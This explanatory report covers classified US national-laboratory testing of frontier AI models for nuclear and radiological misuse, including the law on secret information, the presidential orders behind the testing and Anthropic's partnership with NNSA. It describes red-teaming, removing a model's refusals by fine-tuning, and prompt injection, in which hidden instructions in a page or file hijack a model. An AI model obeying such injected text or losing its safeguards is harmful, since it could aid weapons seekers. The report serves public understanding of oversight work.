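# Classified Testing of Frontier AI Models at US National Laboratories

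## National laboratories, secret information and AI model testing

In classified testing of frontier AI models, government specialists use secret knowledge, and often secret computer systems, to find out whether the most capable general-purpose models could help someone build a nuclear, biological or other weapon of mass harm. The United States has done this since 2024, chiefly through the Department of Energy (DOE) and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous DOE agency responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. The models come from private companies such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Most of what the testers find stays secret, and the public record consists of press releases, company documents, presidential orders and some news reporting.

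### The department, the agency and the laboratories

DOE is responsible for nuclear weapons work because it inherited that work, along with authority over nuclear secrets, from the Atomic Energy Commission. The Army had built the first atomic bombs in the wartime Manhattan Project. *Security Classification of Information* recounts that Congress, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, moved all of atomic energy to the commission, a five-member civilian body, but kept the Army's rigid controls on information.

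The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, according to its *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). Three of them are weapons laboratories: Los Alamos and Sandia, both in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. Their scientists design warheads and vouch for those already in the stockpile, and much of that work is simulation. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that Brandon Williams, the NNSA administrator, has described his agency as the world's leading customer for high-performance computing over the past 30 years because it needs to model thermonuclear detonations. Livermore's El Capitan machine can perform 2.79 quintillion calculations a second at its peak, according to Hoagland's congressional testimony, *Hoagland opening statement*. The laboratories therefore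 have both people who know what a working weapon requires and secure computers large enough to run a modern AI model. A company could buy the computers, but it could not hire the people and have them talk freely about what they know.

Contractors run the weapons laboratories under federal supervision. At Livermore the contractor is Lawrence Livermore National Security (LLNS), which the government grades every year. The Department of Energy's *LLNL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026) credits LLNS with work that includes support for international nuclear security exercises and a cancer drug candidate developed with supercomputing and AI. A specialist who tests an AI model may therefore be a contractor's employee rather than a civil servant, and public accounts seldom make clear which. Testing commercial models is a recent addition to the agency's work. In War on the Rocks' *This Is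 Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Williams wrote that his foremost responsibility is to speed up the modernization of the nuclear stockpile and of the plants and laboratories that support it.

### Levels, Restricted Data and clearances

A US government secret has a level and a category. The level reflects the damage a leak would do. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the rule for nuclear secrets in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires officials to mark information Top Secret if its release could cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security and Secret if the damage would be "serious". Confidential, the lowest level, covers information whose release would pose undue risk to the common defense and security.

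The category depends on the legal basis for the secrecy. Most secrets are National Security Information, which officials classify under an executive order, so a president can change the terms. Restricted Data is secret under the Atomic Energy Act, which defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except what the Department of Energy (DOE) has declassified or removed from the category. According to *A Classification Overview of Restricted Data (RD) and Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* (2010), a DOE leaflet for newly cleared staff, only DOE may decide that information is Restricted Data or declassify it. Restricted Data is never declassified automatically, whereas National Security Information can be declassified on a set date.

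Lawyers sometimes call such information "born secret". New information that fits the definition is treated as classified from the start, until the director of DOE's Office of Classification rules on it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* (FRD and TFNI are related categories of nuclear secret) requires the director to consider, among other things, whether knowledgeable observers already know the information and whether it would help terrorists or a would-be nuclear state. If there is still significant doubt that the information needs to be secret, the director must not classify it.

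Information can fall under these rules even if nobody stole it. In 1979 DOE won a temporary court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, although the writer had compiled it from public sources. Language models also learn largely from public text and are good at combining scattered information.

To see Restricted Data, a person needs both a clearance and a need to know. DOE issues two clearances of its own. A Q clearance permits access to Restricted Data up to Top Secret, while the lower L clearance permits access only up to Confidential. The background check for a Q clearance corresponds to the one for a Defense Department Top Secret clearance, but the two clearances cover different kinds of secrets. An intelligence analyst with an ordinary Top Secret clearance may read agents' reports but have no access to warhead designs. The need-to-know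 rule further limits cleared people to the secrets their task requires, so a specialist in one part of a weapon has no general right to the files on another.

A classified enclave is a computer system, on site or in a government cloud, that officials have approved to process information up to a stated level. On 30 June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced one built with Amazon Web Services, the first cloud authorized across the whole enterprise for Secret Restricted Data. It is intended to connect the agency's laboratories, plants and other sites. The announced authorization covers only Secret, so Top Secret Restricted Data presumably has to stay on other systems. Before weapons scientists can question an AI model freely, someone must install it in an enclave approved for the right level. Otherwise, the scientists have to limit themselves to questions that are allowed on an unclassified computer.

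### What a company can test by itself

AI developers look for dangerous abilities in two main ways, red-teaming and measuring uplift. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) describes red-teaming as a process in which "experts test systems by trying to break them". In this setting, a specialist poses as someone who wants a weapon and tries to get useful help from the model. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains uplift as the assistance a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows. Researchers usually measure it with a controlled trial in which one group works with the model, another uses the tools people had before, and graders compare the results. Red-teaming can turn up a frightening answer, but an uplift trial is better at showing whether the answer would have made any difference, since a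 search engine might have supplied the same thing.

DOE's rule lists biology and medicine among the basic sciences it presumes to be unclassified, and no other statute creates a biological version of Restricted Data. The government can still classify its own biological work under the executive order, such as intelligence on a foreign weapons programme, but virologists are mostly free to share their expertise. A developer can therefore hire them, write test questions with them, keep the answer key and publish the scores. If it withholds hazardous details, it does so mainly on its own judgement of the risk.

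Anthropic did most of this for Claude Opus 4.6, a model it released in February 2026. In one uplift trial, twenty people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on novel biological workflows. Some had the model, and the control group had only the internet. Participants with the model performed about twice as well, but the graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. Readers can object to the small sample, the task or the grading because Anthropic described all three in the system card, the safety document it issues with a new model.

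The nuclear section of the same system card is one paragraph long. Anthropic does not run its own nuclear or radiological tests. It relies on NNSA to run them and does not publish the results. NNSA gives the company "only high-level metrics and guidance".

Suppose, for example, that a weapons scientist knows that programmes starting from nothing tend to stall at a certain stage, K. She asks the model how to get past K, and it proposes method A. She knows from her classified work that A fails but that a closely related method, B, succeeds, so she marks the answer "wrong, but dangerously close". Her question may be secret because it reveals that programmes stall at K. The correct answer, B, is secret. Her mark may be secret too, even though it contains no physics, because anyone with the transcript could infer from it that a method similar to A works. An engineer at the company who saw a few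 hundred such marks could work towards B without ever being told what it was.

A company that writes its own questions has no secret to protect, but it also has no classified answers to grade against. It can still test the model on open subjects such as civilian power reactors, most of which DOE presumes unclassified. A high score there would show that the model knows the published literature. NNSA's specialists are needed to test whether the model can go beyond that literature, to things only a weapons programme has learned.

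If the model did produce B, the transcript on the company's server might itself fit the definition of Restricted Data. Under the rule, new information of that kind is presumed to be classified. But DOE can classify information generated privately, outside a government contract, only through a written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy, followed by a public notice that need not reveal any details. Neither provision mentions AI models, and their wording doesn't make clear how they would apply to a chatbot's answer.

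NNSA can still cooperate by writing material at a level it can share. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a list of warning signs that the agency prepared for the company in this way. But the company must rely on the agency's choice of what to share, and it cannot check that choice against the underlying secret information.

### Testing a model, using it and securing it

National laboratories appear in AI news for several reasons, which are easy to confuse. DOE's 2024 statement, for example, listed safety testing of frontier models alongside facilities that would "harness frontier AI for scientific research and intelligence analysis".

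Testing a model for danger means asking what a malicious user could get out of it. NNSA's questioning of Claude is of this kind. So is much cyber testing, despite the name. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, examined Claude Opus 4.6 over one week, it gave the model hundreds of cyber challenges and had it assist specialists with real tasks. According to Anthropic, the work exposed previously unknown flaws in other organisations' software. CAISI was measuring what the model could do to computer systems, its own safety as a piece of software being another matter. (FedScoop reports that the unit has recently taken a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

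Laboratory staff who use a model in their work have the opposite aim, since they want as much help from it as they can get. In August 2025 NNSA (2025) announced that Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer on a classified network, was running OpenAI's reasoning models for national security research. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) presented Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that its teams had developed with the help of AI and 3D printing. Announcements like these show that an agency trusts a model enough to work with it, but they are not evidence that anyone at the laboratory tried to get weapons advice out of it.

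Security testing concerns attacks on the model itself. A common one is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file and the model obeys them as if they came from its user. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 for this separately, in coding, computer use and web browsing. A laboratory would want such results before giving a model access to its files. But they don't measure nuclear knowledge. A model that resists every hidden instruction might still answer a user's dangerous question, and a model could be easy to hijack even if it knows nothing about weapons.

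### The cases by date

- **April 2024:** NNSA begins red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet on a Top Secret system, by Axios' account; Anthropic now dates the partnership from February.
- **July 2024:** OpenAI and Los Alamos announce a study of AI assistance in laboratory biology.
- **August 2024:** The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signs testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- **October 2024:** A presidential memorandum, NSM-25, orders classified nuclear and biological testing.
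- **21 August 2025:** Anthropic announces a program that flags worrying nuclear conversations, built with NNSA, as covered in Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).
- **28 August 2025:** NNSA announces that OpenAI models are running on Venado.
- **By 6 March 2026:** President Trump tells federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology, as reported by Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*.
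- **June 2026:** Trump asks developers for voluntary access to new models up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*; NSM-25 ends the same month.
- **August 2026:** The National Security Agency takes a key role in the voluntary programme, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.
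- **By September 2026:** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the company has submitted its Astra model for review, CBS News reports.

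## The presidential orders behind classified testing

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on safe AI development, on 30 October 2023. It matters for classified testing mostly because it called for a separate national security memorandum on AI, which Biden signed as NSM-25 on 24 October 2024. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He did not revoke NSM-25 until June 2026.

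### What the NNSA had to build

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25, 2024) divided the testing of frontier models among several agencies. The Commerce Department, through its AI Safety Institute (later CAISI), would lead unclassified testing before release for cyber, biological, chemical and some other risks. The Department of Energy would lead on nuclear risk. Agencies with secret expertise would also run classified tests. All of this testing was voluntary for the companies.

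Section 3.3(f) gave the department, acting mainly through the NNSA, 120 days to "seek to develop the capability to perform rapid systematic testing" of nuclear and radiological risks from AI models. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) This wording is weaker than the instruction to the National Security Agency (NSA), which "shall develop" a capability for classified cyber testing by the same deadline. The NNSA could argue that it had complied if it had tried to develop the capability but was running late.

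Biden was more specific about what the capability should include. The NNSA needed computers that could run both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that draw on Restricted Data and secret information about threats. It had to develop and update automated evaluations, which give a model a fixed set of questions and score the answers automatically. It also needed an interface for human specialists to red-team a model. Testers can use the automated evaluations to compare each new model with the last one, and specialists can follow up on odd answers that no one thought to write a question about.

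The remaining item was "technical and legal tooling" for moving models into these facilities quickly and securely. It covered the government's own models, open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) and proprietary models. Proprietary models are presumably the hardest to move, because the company has to let a copy of its most valuable asset into a government-approved enclave, and both sides have to agree on who may handle it there.

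Within 180 days, the department had to use the new capability on a real model and finish an initial evaluation no more than 30 days after the NNSA received the model. The 30 days began only when the model was available "at an appropriate classification level", so time lawyers spent arranging the transfer did not count.

The NNSA also had to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or other changes that might improve their performance. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and testers who get only refusals learn little about what a model knows. Fine-tuning can remove those refusals, and someone who stole the model or downloaded an open-weight one could do the same.

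### Who was to see the results

A second 30-day rule applied to every agency that ran or paid for safety tests of AI systems. NSM-25 required them to share their results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days of completing a test, "consistent with applicable protections for classified and controlled information". That condition weakens the rule considerably for nuclear results. An institute employee without the right clearance and a need to know could not read a finding that contained Restricted Data, so the NNSA could follow the rule and still send little more than a summary.

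Together, the two rules allowed up to 60 days between the NNSA receiving a model and the institute receiving any result. Section 3.3 did not require the developer to delay the model's release in the meantime.

NSM-25 required the department to send its fullest assessment to the President, through his national security adviser, within 270 days and at least once a year after that. The assessment had to summarize the findings on each model tested in the previous 12 months, judge whether the test methods were good enough, and recommend any corrective action, including steps to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. The last requirement apparently reflected a concern that a tested model might itself leak nuclear secrets, but NSM-25 did not specify what the government should do with such a model.

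If any agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, the AI Safety Institute was to be the main channel for telling the developer. Section 3.3 did not require anyone to publish the nuclear assessments, even in summary.

### The chemical and biological half

Section 3.3(g) gave the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute 210 days to write a roadmap for future classified evaluations of what advanced models could contribute to deliberate chemical and biological threats. It gave the Department of Energy 270 days to set up a pilot project that could supply experts, infrastructure and facilities for such tests. Homeland Security was to advise throughout on whether proposed tests were feasible and what their results meant.

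This mandate was much weaker than the nuclear one. It set no deadline for testing models for classified biological risk and required no yearly assessment for the President. One reason may be that the government had less to build on, since biology has no counterpart to Restricted Data. Another may be that a secret government project studying how an AI model could help make a pathogen more dangerous might look like a weapons programme to outsiders. The instructions for the roadmap required safeguards so that others would not misread the evaluations as "offensive capability development". Nuclear evaluations have less of this problem because the United States openly has nuclear weapons.

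The Department of Energy made the same distinction in a summary of NSM-25 that it issued the day after the signing. It said it would "lead" the testing for nuclear and radiological risk but "coordinate" across the government on chemical, biological and other threats.

### Which deadlines the agencies met

Counted from 24 October 2024, the department's main testing deadlines fell on these dates:

| Due | Responsible | Task |
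|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | Energy, mainly through the NNSA | Seek to develop rapid, systematic nuclear and radiological testing |
| 22 April 2025 | Energy | Complete initial evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it |
| 22 May 2025 | Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | Write a roadmap for classified chemical and biological evaluations |
| 21 July 2025 | Energy | Set up a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests |
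| 21 July 2025, then yearly | Energy | Send the President an assessment of nuclear and radiological findings |

The NNSA certainly did some of the nuclear work, but it is hard to match that work to the deadlines in NSM-25. The agency began red-teaming Claude at least six months before the memorandum, so part of the capability existed before Biden ordered it. Anthropic relied on the NNSA for its nuclear testing in February 2026, which suggests that the agency could by then examine new models more or less routinely. This does not show that the automated evaluations or the transfer arrangements were ready by February 2025, or that the NNSA ever finished a test within 30 days.

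The reporting duties are harder still to check. The first yearly assessment was due six months into Trump's term and would have gone from the department to the national security adviser and then to the President. Outsiders can't tell whether a classified report was delivered on time or never written. The roadmap was also meant for the national security adviser. The best-known laboratory project in the biological pilot's field, the study by OpenAI and Los Alamos, dates from July 2024. That is too early for it to be a response to NSM-25, although the department could have built on it. This evidence isn't enough to confirm whether the agencies met or missed any particular deadline.

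### What NSPM-11 gives the Secretary of Energy

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". Most of the rest of the memorandum is about getting commercial AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly and making sure that no vendor can switch it off. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

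Six of the memorandum's tasks involve the Secretary of Energy. He is the sole lead on one, which is to develop ways of applying AI to national security missions through the Genesis Mission, the department's large programme for using AI in science. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Trump launched the programme by executive order in November 2025 to speed up discovery with AI, quantum computing and supercomputers.

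He shares two more tasks with the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA. By 3 October 2026, the four were to start exchanging AI data and models across several enclaves and to form partnerships with willing companies to help protect advanced AI technology. In the other three tasks, he only assists other officials, who coordinate with him on a plan for computing facilities and a strategy for AI security, and consult him about a reserve of outside AI experts.

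The company partnerships "may include" joint red-team exercises, but these are optional, and their stated purpose is to protect the technology, including against distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. The Congressional Research Service also reads the provision as concerning the security of data centres and AI technologies. Testers in such exercises would most naturally attack the company's defences rather than question its model about bombs. But the memorandum doesn't define red-teaming, so the NNSA could probably include nuclear questions if a company were willing.

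The computing plan should include an "AI test range for national security use cases", if Congress provides the money. The phrase "use cases" suggests the range would try out tools for the government's own work. A separate provision orders the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence to write standard methods for testing and evaluating AI in national security. It does not mention the Secretary of Energy. Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed three days earlier, concerns models' cyber capabilities, and the Congressional Research Service lists no task in it for the Department of Energy.

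The public text of NSPM-11 does not keep the duty to test models for nuclear, chemical or biological misuse, and the words "nuclear", "chemical" and "biological" do not appear in it. It also has nothing like the 30-day rule on sharing results or the yearly assessment for the President. Trump did order an exchange of models across enclaves, which might make it easier to bring a commercial model onto a classified system. Biden had wanted the NNSA to arrange that as part of its testing work, but Trump ordered the exchange for "mission applications", meaning use.

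In the memorandum, Trump also promised a classified annex on sensitive national security issues within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. That annex could include a testing duty for the NNSA, which leaves a large gap in this reading. NSM-25 had a classified annex too, and its fate is unclear from the order to rescind that memorandum "and associated guidance".

### What authority the NNSA has left

A presidential memorandum directs agencies in using powers and money that they mostly have already from Congress. If a president withdraws the memorandum, the agencies keep those powers. Trump's NSPM-11 states in section 7 that nothing in it impairs "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". The NNSA is still responsible for nonproliferation, and the Department of Energy still controls Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. Neither the NNSA nor a willing company appears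 to need a presidential order to have cleared specialists question a model about nuclear weapons.

As far as public documents show, NNSA testing now relies on general statutory authority and the developer's consent. The history only partly supports this view. The NNSA began testing Claude before NSM-25 existed, but Executive Order 14110 was in force at the time, so this doesn't prove that the agency would have acted without a presidential policy.

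Without the mandate, the NNSA can now drop the tests with fine-tuned models, take longer than 30 days, or stop testing altogether without breaching any published order. Its officials can still work with Commerce, for example through the TRAINS Taskforce, the group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes for national-security testing. But this work is voluntary, which makes it easier to cut when budgets are tight than work the President has ordered. The public text also no longer makes clear which agency leads on nuclear risk from AI.

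Of the two things the testing relies on, consent may be the weaker. By March 2026 Trump had told federal agencies to stop working with the technology of Anthropic, the developer with the longest known history of NNSA testing. In NSPM-11 the White House tells the heads of agencies with national security systems to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. They may grant waivers of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". An agency could therefore keep testing the models of a company that the administration had otherwise excluded, but it would have to report the exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

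Congress could give the work a firmer legal basis by passing the ATOMIC Act. According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, the bill would create a nuclear evaluation programme at the department and require the largest developers to give it access.

### The "Super Intelligence" initiatives

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents wherever the law allows, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The new phrase in an announcement therefore does not indicate a new task. For example, the research awards "to advance Super Intelligence for science" that the Department of Energy announced on 8 October added 18 projects to the Genesis Mission, according to the title and summary of the department's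 *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October, is the initiative with the most potential to change who tests what. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* names three other members, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary will also take part. None of these officials comes from the Department of Energy, although the published list may be incomplete.

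The force's job is to coordinate federal policy and consult companies, consumers, religious groups and operators of critical infrastructure. Press coverage into early December 2026 describes the force only in outline and does not appear to mention a testing role for the department or its laboratories, though the force's charter could include one.

Two related moves also leave out the laboratories. The Justice Department has formed its own Super Intelligence task force, which National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes as a body for coordinating investigations and prosecutions. The White House has asked officials at CAISI, under its new name, to report to it informally, two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). That could bring the results of Commerce's testing closer to the President,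 but it does not restore the NNSA's yearly assessment.

Clayton's group has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and what the federal government should do about them. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027.

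## Anthropic and the NNSA: testing Claude on a Top Secret system

As far as the public record shows, the NNSA has tested Claude for longer than it has tested any other company's model. The arrangement is voluntary. Most public information about it comes from two announcements, in November 2024 and August 2025, and from short passages in Anthropic's system cards.

### From a pilot to regular testing

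In April 2024 the NNSA began questioning Claude 3 Sonnet to find out whether people could misuse it to develop nuclear weapons. Anthropic kept the project quiet until it told Axios in November, the month after Biden signed NSM-25. The company believed this was the first time a frontier model had run in a top secret environment. Anthropic later dated the partnership to February 2024, which may mean that the two sides reached an agreement some weeks before the testers got access.

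Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare the model for government use. Amazon runs cloud facilities for Top Secret work, so the NNSA's testers probably accessed Claude through one of them. Axios did not report this, though, and the model could also have run on a machine at a government site.

It is also unclear whether the testers could enter Restricted Data. The NNSA had no enterprise-wide cloud for Secret Restricted Data until June 2026, so any cloud the testers used in 2024 either had a narrower approval for such data or was not approved for it at all. Without approval, the testers could have used their secret knowledge to judge Claude's answers but could not have included it in their questions.

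Anthropic described the project as a pilot that would run through February 2025, which gave the NNSA time to test a second model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model had been publicly available since June 2024, so the NNSA's findings could influence later models and safeguards but not the decision to release this one. By contrast, the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the AI Safety Institute in August 2024 provided for tests before release.

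The partnership survived the change of president, at least for a while, although Axios had doubted that such partnerships would. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that it was still working with the NNSA on evaluations. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models "in a secure environment" for a year before the two sides started to develop safeguards together, so the joint work on safeguards began around April 2025. The first joint safeguard was a classifier that sorts harmful nuclear conversations from harmless ones.

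Anthropic presents the partnership as a way to assess proliferation risk, but it may have had a second purpose. In August 2025, Axios described it as an effort to find ways to "safely deploy Claude in top secret environments". The two aims overlap, since a laboratory has to solve the same installation problems whether it wants to test Claude or use it on secret files. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in learning how to solve them. A week before it disclosed the NNSA pilot, it had joined Amazon and Palantir, a data analysis company, in offering Claude to US intelligence agencies.

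### Who asked the questions and who saw the answers

Anthropic says that "NNSA staff" questioned Claude. Wendin Smith, the official who commented for the agency in 2024, was responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, so her office probably ran the tests. Anthropic also thanks the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which helped build the classifier. It does not say which laboratories took part or whether their scientists questioned Claude themselves, although the laboratories have much of the relevant expertise.

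Claude's answers appeared on a Top Secret system, so only people with a clearance and a need to know could read them. Some Anthropic employees may have had both. If none did, the company's engineers had to improve Claude without seeing the conversations in which it had answered badly.

Besides high-level metrics and guidance, the NNSA gave Anthropic its list of warning signs and some example prompts after the first year. Anthropic could not read the agency specialists' conversations with Claude. The specialists also could not simply read real users' conversations to see how the public asks about nuclear weapons, because Anthropic had to protect its users' data.

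Neither side has published enough about the design of the tests for an outsider to judge them:

| Detail | What is public | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | NNSA staff, over about a year; no number of people or hours | A few afternoons of failed attempts would be weak evidence of safety |
| Tasks | The general aim of finding nuclear and radiological misuse | Asking for single facts is easier to arrange than working through a whole project, but less realistic |
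| Version of the model | Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet during the pilot | A model that refuses may know more than it reveals |
| Tools | Nothing | A model that can search documents and run code is more useful than one that only chats |
| Pass mark | Nothing | Readers can't tell how much help the NNSA would consider too much |
| Results | Nothing for any model | Readers can't compare models or check for a trend |

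The version of Claude tested and the tools it is given could change a result considerably, as Anthropic's own biological tests suggest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 explains that the company ran its red-teaming and uplift trials on a "helpful-only" model, one without the training that makes Claude refuse harmful requests. For its automated tests, Anthropic reported the highest score that any version achieved, and for knowledge questions it gave the model search and research tools.

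The NNSA may have had none of this. Top Secret systems normally have no connection to the public internet, so unless the testers loaded a library of documents, their copy of Claude could not look anything up. In that case, an ordinary user at home might have had a more capable assistant than the government's weapons specialists. Testing fine-tuned models as well, as Biden instructed in NSM-25, would have dealt with the refusals, but it is not publicly known whether the NNSA did this with Claude.

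### What Anthropic publishes about nuclear risk

The Opus 4.6 card has a single paragraph on nuclear testing, followed by about twelve pages of biological evaluations. Anthropic withholds the nuclear results. It says it has partners in all the weapons fields and will "rely on them for chemical, radiological, and nuclear weapons assessments". Its own staff focus on biology, where they expect the worst consequences.

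The NNSA's findings nevertheless help Anthropic decide a model's AI Safety Level (ASL), which the company does announce. A higher level requires stronger protections. A model reaches the ASL-3 threshold for weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create, obtain and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It reaches the ASL-4 threshold if it can substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Staff write up the evidence in a report, a separate internal team criticises it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

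In February 2026 Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 protections and judged that current models fell short of the ASL-4 threshold. This assessment appears to cover nuclear weapons, for which ASL-4 is probably the more relevant threshold because only states have built them. But nearly all the evidence readers can examine concerns biological risk. On nuclear risk, they have to trust both the NNSA's judgement and Anthropic's interpretation of a short summary of it.

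That interpretation may not be simple. Anthropic measures a model's help against what people could have achieved with the tools available in 2023. If the NNSA compares Claude with something else, such as today's search engines or an earlier Claude model, someone at Anthropic has to convert the NNSA's findings to the 2023 baseline without seeing the underlying tests.

There is a reasonable case for withholding even a bare verdict. If the NNSA published a finding that a model gave real help with a weapon, would-be proliferators would learn which model to use. Publishing only the good results would not solve this, because readers would soon infer a bad result whenever none was published. Never publishing results avoids the problem, but the public then cannot distinguish a model that passed easily from one that needed new safeguards first.

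### The objection that Claude has no secrets to give away

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. According to the institute, she regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help someone build a nuclear weapon as "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has no secrets to protect.

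Her criticism of the classifier also applies to the red-teaming that preceded it. If specialists probe a model for secrets it has never seen and get nothing useful, they learn something about its training data, but little about its safeguards or about whether their test could catch a dangerous model.

Anthropic's disclosures about its training data mostly support her premise. It trained Opus 4.6 on public web pages up to May 2025, non-public data from third parties, data from contractors and from users who had opted in, and data it generated itself. The list does not include classified files, and Anthropic's web crawler does not open pages that require a password or login. The training data could still include secrets leaked onto the open web, and Anthropic does not itemise what it obtained from third parties.

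The main reply is that a model can be dangerous without secret information, because it can help people combine what is already public. Anthropic's description of its weapons tests fits this concern. The company primarily studies whether a model can help someone through long projects that require both knowledge and skill, fail easily and often have bottlenecks. It writes that its automated tests "were not attempts to elicit single pieces of information". A person might be stuck on a problem even though all the relevant papers are publicly available, because the papers belong to different fields and use different terms. A model trained on them could find the right ones and explain how they fit together.

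Khlaaf's reply is strong where a step requires measurements that only a weapons programme has made, because a model cannot reliably infer the missing data and may produce a wrong answer that sounds confident. It is weaker where the information is public but hard to put together, or where people fail through ordinary mistakes that a tutor would catch.

The NNSA's specialists can tell a plausible mistake from a real discovery, so their results would largely settle the argument with Khlaaf. While those results stay secret, her doubts about the value of the tests are hard to refute. A reassuring result would also soon be out of date, because a newer model may draw better conclusions from the same public papers. The NNSA would therefore have to repeat its tests even if no secret ever entered Claude's training data.

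### The supply chain risk dispute

A dispute over military contracts put this arrangement in doubt. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Salem reports that in later negotiations Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to employ weapons without human involvement. The Pentagon demanded access for every lawful purpose. The dispute came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down a missile heading for the United States in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

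On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026) and gave them six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk the same day. The government typically reserves this label for US adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*. Hegseth told Congress that Anthropic's restrictions on the use of its products created national security risks and that no milder measure was reasonably available.

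The formal designation followed within days. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, dates it to 3 March, and Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026) to 4 March. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) called the step unprecedented and warned that it could force other government contractors to stop using Claude.

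Hegseth had based the designation on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. The company won in California in late August, when the judge found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). It lost before the federal appeals court in Washington on 25 September (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

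The difference came largely from the wording of the two statutes. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), the statute in the Washington case, covers manipulation by "any person". In a two-to-one ruling, the judges there decided that it does not require malice. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

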